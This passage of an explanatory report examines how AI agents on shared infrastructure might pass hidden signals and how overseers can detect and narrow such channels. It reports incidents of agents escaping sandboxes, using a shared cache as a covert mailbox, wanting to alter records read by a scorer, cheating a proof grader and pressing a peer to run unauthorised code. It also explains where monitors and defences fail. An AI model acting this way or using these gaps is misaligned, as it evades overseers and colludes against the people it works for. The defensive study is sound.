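| Tells B openly what A thinks | Whether B would change its verdict if it knew |
| Removes B's deadline | Whether A's activity informs B or merely stops it from finishing |

The third control, which is easy to forget, checks whether B responds to A's opinion when the company states it outright. If B ignores the opinion even then, the verdict is the wrong behaviour to measure, because a working channel wouldn't change it. The last control separates hidden communication from interference, which needs a different repair. For example, A may run so many tests that B runs out of time and rejects the change by default, which harms the review but gives B no information about A's opinion.

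### How many runs?

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so B may approve a change in one run and reject it in the next under identical conditions. Switching off the random choice does not remove all the variation, because a server can still produce slightly different results depending on which other requests it processes at the same time. It would also make B tend to follow a single line of reasoning, which may not be typical. The company therefore has to compare approval rates over many runs.

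The next table gives the number of runs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of each stated size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false finding.

| B's approval rate after the two briefings | Accuracy of guessing the briefing from B's verdict | Information per review | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits | 30 |
| 40% and 60% | 60% | 0.029 bits | 194 |
| 45% and 55% | 55% | 0.007 bits | 784 |
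| 49% and 51% | 51% | 0.0003 bits | About 19,600 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The third row corresponds to the 55 per cent limit that the company might set under a small message criterion. Checking that limit with two-hour reviews would take 1,568 hours of reviewing. The company could do many runs at once, but each would need its own copy of the cache and queue so that the runs don't interfere with each other.

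The company should use borderline code changes that B approves about half the time, because B will approve an obviously sound change whatever it learns about A. It should also use several changes, because 784 runs on one would show only how the reviewers behave on that change.

To test whether chance could explain a difference, an analyst can shuffle the labels that record which briefing A received, recalculate the difference and repeat this thousands of times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The analyst should decide in advance which behaviour to compare, because checking 20 kinds of behaviour at the 5 per cent level produces one false effect on average.

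### What the result means

A clear difference shows that A's knowledge affected B by a route outside the messages. A may not have meant to communicate, since B could have drawn its own conclusion from a library in the cache. To find which shared resource carried the information, the company can separate all of them and restore them one at a time until the effect returns.

A null result can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If B approves equally often in both groups over 784 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in approval rates still extends about 7 percentage points in either direction.

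B may also have learned A's opinion without acting on it during the review. Two fresh copies may lack a convention that they would develop over months of working together, so the company should repeat the experiment with agents that have a shared history. Agents that recognise a test may behave differently. Because nobody asked these agents to communicate, the experiment measures what they do in ordinary work, not what they could do if instructed to. An overseer who needs to know whether a channel exists still has to analyse the infrastructure.

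Rerunning events with a communication removed is still a proposal for agents on shared infrastructure. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) first defined collusion to include a causal condition, that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without a communication it received. They dropped the condition because an overseer can't always rerun events with one thing changed. They could have rerun events this way in their own simulations, and they plan to in future work.

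An analyst can use logs to test for Granger causality, meaning whether earlier messages help predict later harmful actions. This test would not rule out a common cause that affected agent A before agent B, such as a fault that both reviewers notice but A reaches sooner.

OpenAI's October tests also ruled out a common cause by using invented secrets, but OpenAI told the agents to communicate. The replay experiment would apply the same safeguard to agents doing their ordinary work.

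### Looking for signals in timing records

Network engineers have developed statistical tests that search existing records for covert timing channels. Serdar Cabuk and colleagues proposed one in 2004, based on the gaps between packets, the small units in which networks carry data. An analyst divides the gaps into batches, measures how widely they vary within each batch, and checks whether that spread changes over time. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the gaps in batch i, the score is

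`regularity = SD( |σi − σj| / σi )`, taken over all pairs of batches with i < j

Ordinary traffic is steady at some times and erratic at others, so the spread of its delays varies between batches, which gives a high score. A sender who encodes every bit with the same few delays produces a similar spread in each batch, so a low score is suspicious.

Steven Gianvecchio and Haining Wang used entropy instead in 2007. One of their measures describes how the gaps are distributed, and it changes if a sender favours certain delays. The other measures how uncertain the next gap is given the previous ones, and it can reveal a repeating pattern even when the overall distribution looks normal. This second measure includes a correction for patterns that appear only once, since a long pattern may not recur in a short record and would then look perfectly predictable. An analyst needs both measures because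 some channels disturb only one.

Statistical tests of timing work better on a stream of thousands of packets than on a code reviewer that may make only a few dozen tool calls. The reviewer could send a one-bit verdict with a single long pause, which leaves no distribution to examine. Ordinary agents would also cause false alarms. A script that checks the test queue every ten seconds is extremely regular, but it may only be waiting for a result.

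The tests look more promising for frequent measurements of processor or disk load, where a signal requires many changes in a short time. Developers would first have to record normal agent work on the same machines. Using the tests on agents has still only been proposed, and even on networks, a sender that imitates normal traffic is harder to detect.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can keep this text. The written reasoning provided some of the best evidence in the Artifactory case. When one agent found the board, it described the shared cache as "a covert mailbox among agents". Others expressed excitement at discovering that they weren't alone. An overseer who read these lines would not have had to infer communication from matching behaviour.

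The reasoning sometimes also recorded a message's effect. The agent that started the main board sent a file of findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the newer agent noted that its predecessor had already inspected a piece of source code, so it didn't need to check that itself. From this, an investigator can learn what information arrived, who sent it and what the receiver did differently. A tool-call log would show only that the newer agent never opened the source code, which could have many explanations.

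However, agents can be wrong about causes. When others joined the board, the agent that had started it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR believes that it didn't fully understand its own part in inspiring them. Because an agent can mistake influence for similar behaviour in this way, an investigator still has to check its written reasoning against the messages and tool calls.

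The investigators were also fortunate that the agents showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data clearly wanted to alter the record of their actions, which they believed an automated scorer would read, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50 per cent. A scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too. METR suggests that the agents may have treated their reasoning differently because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. Other agents, or the same ones under different training, might be less open.

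OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable, meaning a reader is less likely to learn from it what the model is doing. This is consistent with the shared-memory study, in which GPT-6 Astra agents read other agents' results without mentioning another party in their reasoning. A company can reasonably treat an explicit reference to a hidden channel as a serious warning, but finding no such reference should reassure it much less.

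### Measuring the models' internal activity

A company that runs its own models can also record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The probe then scores each new agent.

Rose and colleagues tested this approach with a benchmark called NARCBench. In the standard set-up, four agents work together, and in half of the runs the researchers secretly tell two of them to collude. The colluders can first plan in a private channel. The researchers trained their probes on committee votes and then applied them to new tasks without retraining.

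The reported results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range across four models, using the best scoring method for each.

| Part of the benchmark | Task | Runs per model | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Committee votes in 50 scenarios | 100 | 1.00 |
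| Transfer | Six new kinds of task, including code review and news framing | 72 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Stego | Blackjack with coded table talk | 40 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

In the blackjack game, one colluder kept track of the cards and signalled to the other when to bet heavily. They agreed on a new code in private before each session. In examples reported by Clubic, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should bet nothing, and an excited remark about the dealer's luck meant a bet of 250 dollars. Claude models reading the conversation could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the kind of code in use. When the researchers instead gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committee votes they had trained the probes on, it caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

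Detection was much less reliable in the new tasks. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38 per cent of colluding runs at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of honest ones. That figure is uncertain because this part of the benchmark had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm amounts to nearly 3 per cent. No scoring method was best in every case. For Qwen3-32B, taking the highest score in the group separated code-review runs perfectly, but it scored 0.32, worse than guessing, for sabotage of a software release system.

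NARCBench tests a different problem from hidden communication through shared infrastructure, because its agents had no tools and coordinated entirely through text. Once the blackjack players had settled on their code, the table talk determined the bet, so the messages fully explained the coordination and I(S;R|M) would be zero. A probe might also respond to an agent that intends to signal through a test queue, but NARCBench provides no evidence on this.

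#### Does the probe detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

NARCBench's colluding agents differed from its honest agents in both their behavior and their instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) separated these two differences by adding agents that were told to collude but refused. Its benchmark contains 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 discussions of proposed code changes.

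A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second published type of detector, which the researchers rebuilt because its code was unavailable, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. A probe whose training data included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' prompts contained a sentence stating that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction, the private messages and that sentence from the text the model processed, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In the code reviews it fell to 0.75.

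The instruction is thus another hidden difference that can be mistaken for evidence of collusion. In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same prompt and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still reached 0.73 after they removed the instruction, which suggests that activations contain some information about the decision. The best version of this probe detected 45 per cent of committee attempts while flagging 1 per cent of honest discussions.

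They also showed that testing the detector after the committee has voted can inflate its score. A rule that looks only for votes in favour of the colluders' option scores 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. An evaluation of the two code reviewers should likewise score them before B submits its verdict, and include cases in which A tried to influence B and failed.

Reading the public discussion more carefully would not have helped much. In 57 per cent of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught 5 per cent of attempts at the 1 per cent threshold, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86 per cent. Much of the probe's advantage came from its access to the instruction. That access could still be useful if an attacker gave an agent instructions the overseer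 couldn't see.

The researchers next trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that no prompt mentioned it. The same probe's scores separated these agents from honest ones well, with an AUROC of 0.995. But its existing threshold no longer suited the new setting, and it also flagged between 21 and 28 per cent of honest discussions.

Evidence on agents that collude without instructions is limited. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to pairs of agents that had to check each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from exchanging enough of it to do so properly. Rose and colleagues counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. An agent put its reasons for colluding into words in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that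 the agents may simply have shown poor judgement in the other 227, so those rounds may not have been collusion.

### When almost every alarm is false

A test that works well on one pair of agents can be nearly useless on a large group. About 1,200 agents used the main Artifactory board, which makes 719,400 possible pairs. Suppose 100 pairs in a group of this size are communicating secretly, and a test catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 7,193 pairs that are not, so only 95 of its 7,288 flags, or about 1.3 per cent, will be correct.

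| False-alarm rate | Innocent pairs flagged | Communicating pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28,772 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 7,193 | 95 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 719 | 95 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 72 | 95 | 57% |

The 4 per cent row is realistic. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from code review to committee discussions, a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced 4 per cent. They could correct this by resetting the threshold on honest committee discussions. Confirming a very low rate takes much more data. Their largest set without collusion has 3,894 discussions, so a rate of 0.1 per cent means only four false alarms, and one more or fewer changes the estimate by a quarter.

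A second test on the flagged pairs would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, about 90 communicating pairs and 72 innocent ones would remain, so more than half of the flags would be right. But two tests based on the same logs would probably make the same mistakes. If the first test flagged two identical models because they had the same task, the second would likely flag them too.

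The replay experiment would be a better second test because the coin toss removes those common causes. Running it on all 7,288 flagged pairs would be impractical, since at 784 runs each it would take 5.7 million runs. The company can first reduce the number of pairs by working out which agents share anything. If the infrastructure divides the 1,200 agents into 120 separate groups of ten, only 5,400 pairs could communicate directly. If all 100 communicating pairs are among them, the original test would flag 95 of those 100, plus 53 pairs that aren't communicating. Checking all 148 would then take about 116,000 runs, or 4,440 if the company looked only for effects as large as the one in the first row of the earlier table.

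## How can the channels be narrowed, and what does that cost?

An overseer can narrow a covert channel by removing something the signal depends on, such as the shared resource, the sender's control over when it acts, or the receiver's ability to measure a delay. These defences take money or time, or make the agents' work less useful, and most don't affect other carriers. Developers have begun to build them into agent systems, but the published measurements cover only a small part of what two agents share. Researchers also disagree about whether closing channels is wise, because agents that lose an official way to talk may look for an unofficial one.

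| Defence | What it removes | What two agents could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate resources | The shared property itself | Anything the company forgot to separate |
| Fixed release times | The choice of exactly when to act | The choice of action, and whether to act at all |
| Padding and fixed formats | The choice of size, order or wording | Timing, and any choice the format still allows |
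| Coarse or noisy clocks | The ability to measure short delays | Long delays and stored state |
| Buffered one-way transfer | Most of the signal in receipts | Slow changes in the average delay |
| Predictive mitigation | Most of the choice of output times | A slowly growing number of bits |

### Separating resources

Separation works however the agents encode their messages. If reviewers A and B have separate package caches, nothing A installs can change what B finds in its own. However, the company has to pay for duplicate resources. If each reviewer needs a test machine 30 per cent of the time, one machine could serve both. Giving each reviewer its own machine would double the cost and leave both machines idle 70 per cent of the time.

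Processors are harder to separate, because giving each agent its own usually means giving it a whole host. Ge and colleagues proposed in *Time Protection* that the operating system divide the hardware instead. It would reserve part of the larger shared caches for each program and, when switching programs, empty the small caches they take turns using. Every switch would take the same time, so that its length doesn't reveal how much there was to empty. Programs would run a little slower with less cache, but the company could keep both agents on one host. The design doesn't cover competition for the connection to main memory.

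### Fixing when things happen

Suppose the company releases A's tool calls only at 30-second marks. A call is equally likely to be ready at any moment between two marks, so it waits 15 seconds on average. If A makes 200 calls one after another, the review takes 50 minutes longer. If A can send its calls in groups of four, each group waits only once and the added time falls to 12.5 minutes.

Sending A's calls only at 30-second marks takes away most of its control over timing. A program that could choose each second whether to send a request could pass 3,600 bits an hour to anyone who saw the requests arrive. If at most one call goes out at each mark, A can choose only whether to send it, which limits A to 120 bits an hour. That is still far more than it needs to pass on a verdict about the code. To remove the rest, the company would have to send a dummy call at every mark when A had nothing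 ready. A two-hour review has 240 marks, so a review with 200 real calls would need 40 dummies. An observer would then see one call every 30 seconds, whatever A thought of the code.

The delay doesn't hide which tests A runs, what A adds to the package cache or how large A's files are. It also doesn't stop a program inside the sandbox from loading the processor.

A's jobs can still slow B's. Suppose B's tests take three minutes when the queue is empty and nine when A has filled it. To hide the difference, the company would have to hold every result until, say, ten minutes after B asked for it. Each three-minute test would then take seven minutes longer, adding 84 minutes over twelve tests. B would still learn something from a test that took eleven minutes, because its result would arrive after the ten-minute mark.

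#### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers, 2010) addresses late results with software that predicts when each output will be ready and releases outputs only at the predicted times. While the predictions hold, the timing carries no information, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the schedule in advance. If an output isn't ready in time, the observer learns that a prediction has failed, and the software moves to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the interval.

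Doubling keeps failures rare. If the first interval lasts one unit of time, the next two and the next four, then n failures take at least 2ⁿ − 1 units. A period of T units therefore has room for at most log₂(T + 1) failures, and there are only T moments at which each could happen. The timing can carry no more than

`(log2(T + 1))²` bits

The table applies this bound to outputs that start at 30-second intervals, and compares it with fixed marks that the sender may leave empty.

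| Period | Fixed marks without dummies | Predictive mitigation with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 240 bits | 63 bits |
| One week | 20,160 bits | 204 bits |

The week is 84 times as long as the two-hour review, but the bound is only about three times as high. This slow growth is valuable for a system that runs for months and holds long secrets. It helps much less in a short review, where A could convey its verdict by causing one failure or none. Unintentional delays also slow the system, since one slow test lengthens every later interval. A designer can let the schedule speed up again, but that raises the bound.

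### Hiding size, choice and delay

An observer who can see the length of an agent's outputs may learn something from it even if the contents are encrypted. If an agent can send a report of any length from 1 to 1,024 bytes, the length alone can carry 10 bits. Padding every report to 1,024 bytes removes all 10 bits, but more than triples the traffic if reports average 300 bytes. Padding each report to the next of four fixed sizes adds much less traffic and leaves at most two bits per report.

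A fixed format does the same for other choices. A can run four test suites in 24 orders, so the order can carry up to 4.6 bits. The company could remove this channel by always running all four in the same order, which would also make the queue look the same whatever A suspects. This rule would protect B's independence, but it would make A a worse reviewer, because A could no longer run extra tests where it has doubts.

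Coarse or noisy clocks work on the receiver's side, by making timing harder to measure. One such scheme is fuzzy time, which Wei-Ming Hu described in 1991 and developed for a secure system from Digital Equipment Corporation. The system ran several virtual machines on one computer, where programs could signal by competing for fast hardware. It added random error to every clock a program could read. This had to include indirect clocks, such as the moment when a disk operation finishes, because a program can measure time by anything that happens regularly.

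Fuzzy time may suit AI agents better than it suited ordinary software. A code reviewer rarely needs to know the time to the millisecond, although it does when measuring a program's speed. Fuzzy time is much less useful against slow carriers. To hide the difference between a three-minute test and a nine-minute one, the company would have to blur B's clocks by several minutes, and then B couldn't tell whether a test had stalled. Random error also averages out if the receiver can repeat the measurement, so noise slows a channel without closing it.

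Sometimes information should flow in only one direction. Suppose the company adds a third agent, C, which reads both reviews and writes the final decision. B sends its findings to C and needs a receipt to confirm they arrived. If C has already seen A's verdict, C could pass that verdict to B by sending receipts quickly or slowly.

Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz designed the pump for this situation in 1993. It is a buffer between the two parties that stores each message and sends the receipt itself. It waits a random time before each receipt, and bases the average wait on how quickly the receiver has recently accepted messages. If it ignored the receiver's speed, a fast sender could fill the buffer and learn from this that the receiver was slow. The receiver, C, can therefore influence the average wait, but it can't control the timing of any single receipt. The design allows this small leak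 in order to keep transfers fast and reliable.

### Two designs for agents

*AgenticOS* proposes an operating system that combines several of these defences. Its kernel gives each agent fixed slices of processor time and, where possible, allocates resources when the agent starts, so an agent's behaviour has less effect on the resources others receive. Everything that leaves the system passes through a gateway that pads messages, controls their pace and accepts only structured fields. Each agent must also declare in advance which sites it will contact and how often.

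Without measurements, nobody can tell how many bits the padding and pacing remove or how much they slow an agent's work. The design also assumes that hardware keeps agents' memory separate, but a channel can remain even when it does. In OpenAI's processor-cache test, a signal passed between two agents although neither read the other's memory. Fixed time slices would not prevent that signal either if the agents ran at the same time on different cores of one processor.

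*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (May 2026), by Alfredo Metere of the company Enclawed, describes a monitor that covers less but has a working implementation. Each outgoing text message goes through ten stages. Early stages remove invisible characters, put structured fields into a standard order and look for encoded data. Later stages replace synonyms with a standard choice or have a language model rephrase the whole message. The last stages control timing and volume.

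The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination, which refills at a set rate. Base64, a common encoding with 64 symbols, can carry six bits per character, so a 40-character block uses up to 240 bits of the budget. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. But it counts only what its scanner recognises, so a verdict that A signals through the test queue uses none of the budget.

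The monitor has two defences against timing channels. The weaker one adds a random delay to every message, which narrows the channel in proportion to the delay allowed. A random delay of a few seconds would do little against an agent that signals by waiting either ten seconds or ten minutes. The stronger one releases messages at a fixed pace, regardless of when the agent tried to send them. Metere acknowledges that only constant-rate release closes a timing channel completely. The monitor can fill gaps with dummy messages, but only if the surrounding software provides a way to send them. Rephrasing also works only if someone has connected a model, and if that model becomes unavailable, the text passes through with its original wording.

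To test the design, Metere built 15 programs that hide data in text, images, audio or message timing, and measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits a receiver recovered. The monitor reduced it to zero for every channel except the average brightness of an image, which it could only limit, because removing that signal would ruin the picture.

A result of zero shows that these 15 programs failed, but a better encoding might still work, and no independent group appears to have built any of the attacks. The measurement also needs a correction because random guesses match some of the hidden bits. With 100 test bits, luck alone adds about 0.007 bits per use to the estimate. That equals the capacity of a channel whose receiver misreads 45 per cent of the bits, so a test that short could not reliably distinguish such a channel from one that carries no information.

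The monitor would not cover most of what the two reviewers share. It handles only messages that leave through its own checkpoint, so signals in the package cache, disk load or processor never reach it. It also relies on the software hosting the agent being sound.

### OpenAI's offline environment

OpenAI's stored copy of the web removes a large class of carriers, since agents in training can no longer leave notes on public wikis. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the environment still connects to outside networks for metrics, logging and authentication, and OpenAI's red-teaming agents found flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and tightened the network rules.

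Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI had also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. This may matter more for communication between agents than the lack of internet access, because agents can't send signals through a service that no longer exists.

Monitoring covers some of the gaps that isolation leaves. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators then examine its reasoning and tool calls. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI describes the wider work of securing its research environments as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

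OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That is much better than what happened, but the test measured how soon the system noticed the escape, and the agents had been exchanging messages before then. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its own investigation. If the new system inherited those improvements, the replay is a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar channel.

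The system flagged the escape of 20 September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours after that, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. How much such delays matter depends on the secret. The reviewers' test queue could carry a verdict with 99 per cent accuracy in two and a half minutes, so an alert after 15 minutes would come too late to protect B's independence. It would still be useful, because the company could discard B's review and start another.

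OpenAI reported in its October statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that its red team found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI mentioned the hardware channels between agents separately and gave no such assurance about them.

Outside checks remain incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to Diario TI, which cites Reuters. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. No published outside assessment measures how much information agents could still pass each other in the new environment.

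### Should agents have a permitted channel?

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study published on 3 September 2026, argues against relying on closed channels. It followed 100 agents that were trying to solve mathematical conjectures. According to The Indian Express, the agents had an official message board, a shared knowledge base and direct messaging. The rules forbade them to deceive the program that graded their proofs.

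Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat, and the method spread through the knowledge base and direct messages. One agent found a trick that turned unsolved conjectures into trivially true statements. Agents began cheating when they reached harder problems.

Other agents then objected without human prompting. They audited fraudulent proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checking process. They used the same channels that had spread the cheating. The researchers concluded that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to set up unmonitored ones, and that developers should provide "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". They also recommended rules that agents help to choose, with penalties that increase for repeated offences.

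The experiment partly supports this, since it shows that agents can use an open channel to share warnings as well as cheats, and an overseer who reads the channel can see both. But all 100 agents had permitted channels, so the experiment can't show what agents without any would have done. The claim about deprivation is an inference from incidents such as the one at OpenAI. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same tasks and package repository, provide only one group with an official board, and count how often agents in each group left notes in the repository.

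OpenAI's agents quickly replaced their message board in July, which gives the claim some support. But they could still create directories in the cache, so the episode is weak evidence of what agents would do if nearly every route were closed.

Redwood Research notes that many of the July agents were looking for a way to cheat when they noticed each other. An official board might have kept them out of the package repository, but they could equally have used it to share their methods sooner. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorised communication spread from multi-agent training. If so, permitting communication in one setting may encourage it in another, although the company has not published an experiment that isolates this cause.

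Messages can also weaken an agent's restraint. In an example from OpenAI, one agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. No study yet lets us predict whether a new group of agents will use its channels to resist misconduct, as the DeepMind agents did, or to press for it, as this agent did.

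The case for strict isolation is strongest where the company needs agents to be independent, because a monitored board would record one agent learning another's verdict but wouldn't prevent it. Agents could also use a permitted channel to agree on a code for a hidden one, perhaps in wording that looks harmless. And somebody has to read the board, which in July would have meant reading more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

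Official bodies have mostly responded to the incidents of 2026 by tightening containment. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people, the UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Tighter permissions would have prevented the first notes on OpenAI's repository, but they would not have prevented the directory names in July unless they also stopped agents from installing packages.

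Isolation becomes much more burdensome as it becomes more complete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams inside them. He doubted that the safety gained would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. In September, an OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, and that this work needs many different tools and resources. OpenAI's October design stops short of full isolation by cutting the models off but keeping the connections that staff need. Its red team found flaws in those connections.

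The two positions conflict less if a company sets rules according to what each group of agents is for. Agents that may cooperate can have an official board like the one in OpenAI's offline environment. Those that must judge independently need isolation, but the company can still remove some of their reasons to contact each other. The first note on OpenAI's repository was a request for a missing file. If A and B could each report a missing file or a broken machine to a human help desk, or decline a task that seemed impossible, they would have less need to ask each other for help. However, the help desk would have to answer each of them on a fixed schedule, because otherwise B could infer from a slow reply that A had also asked for help.
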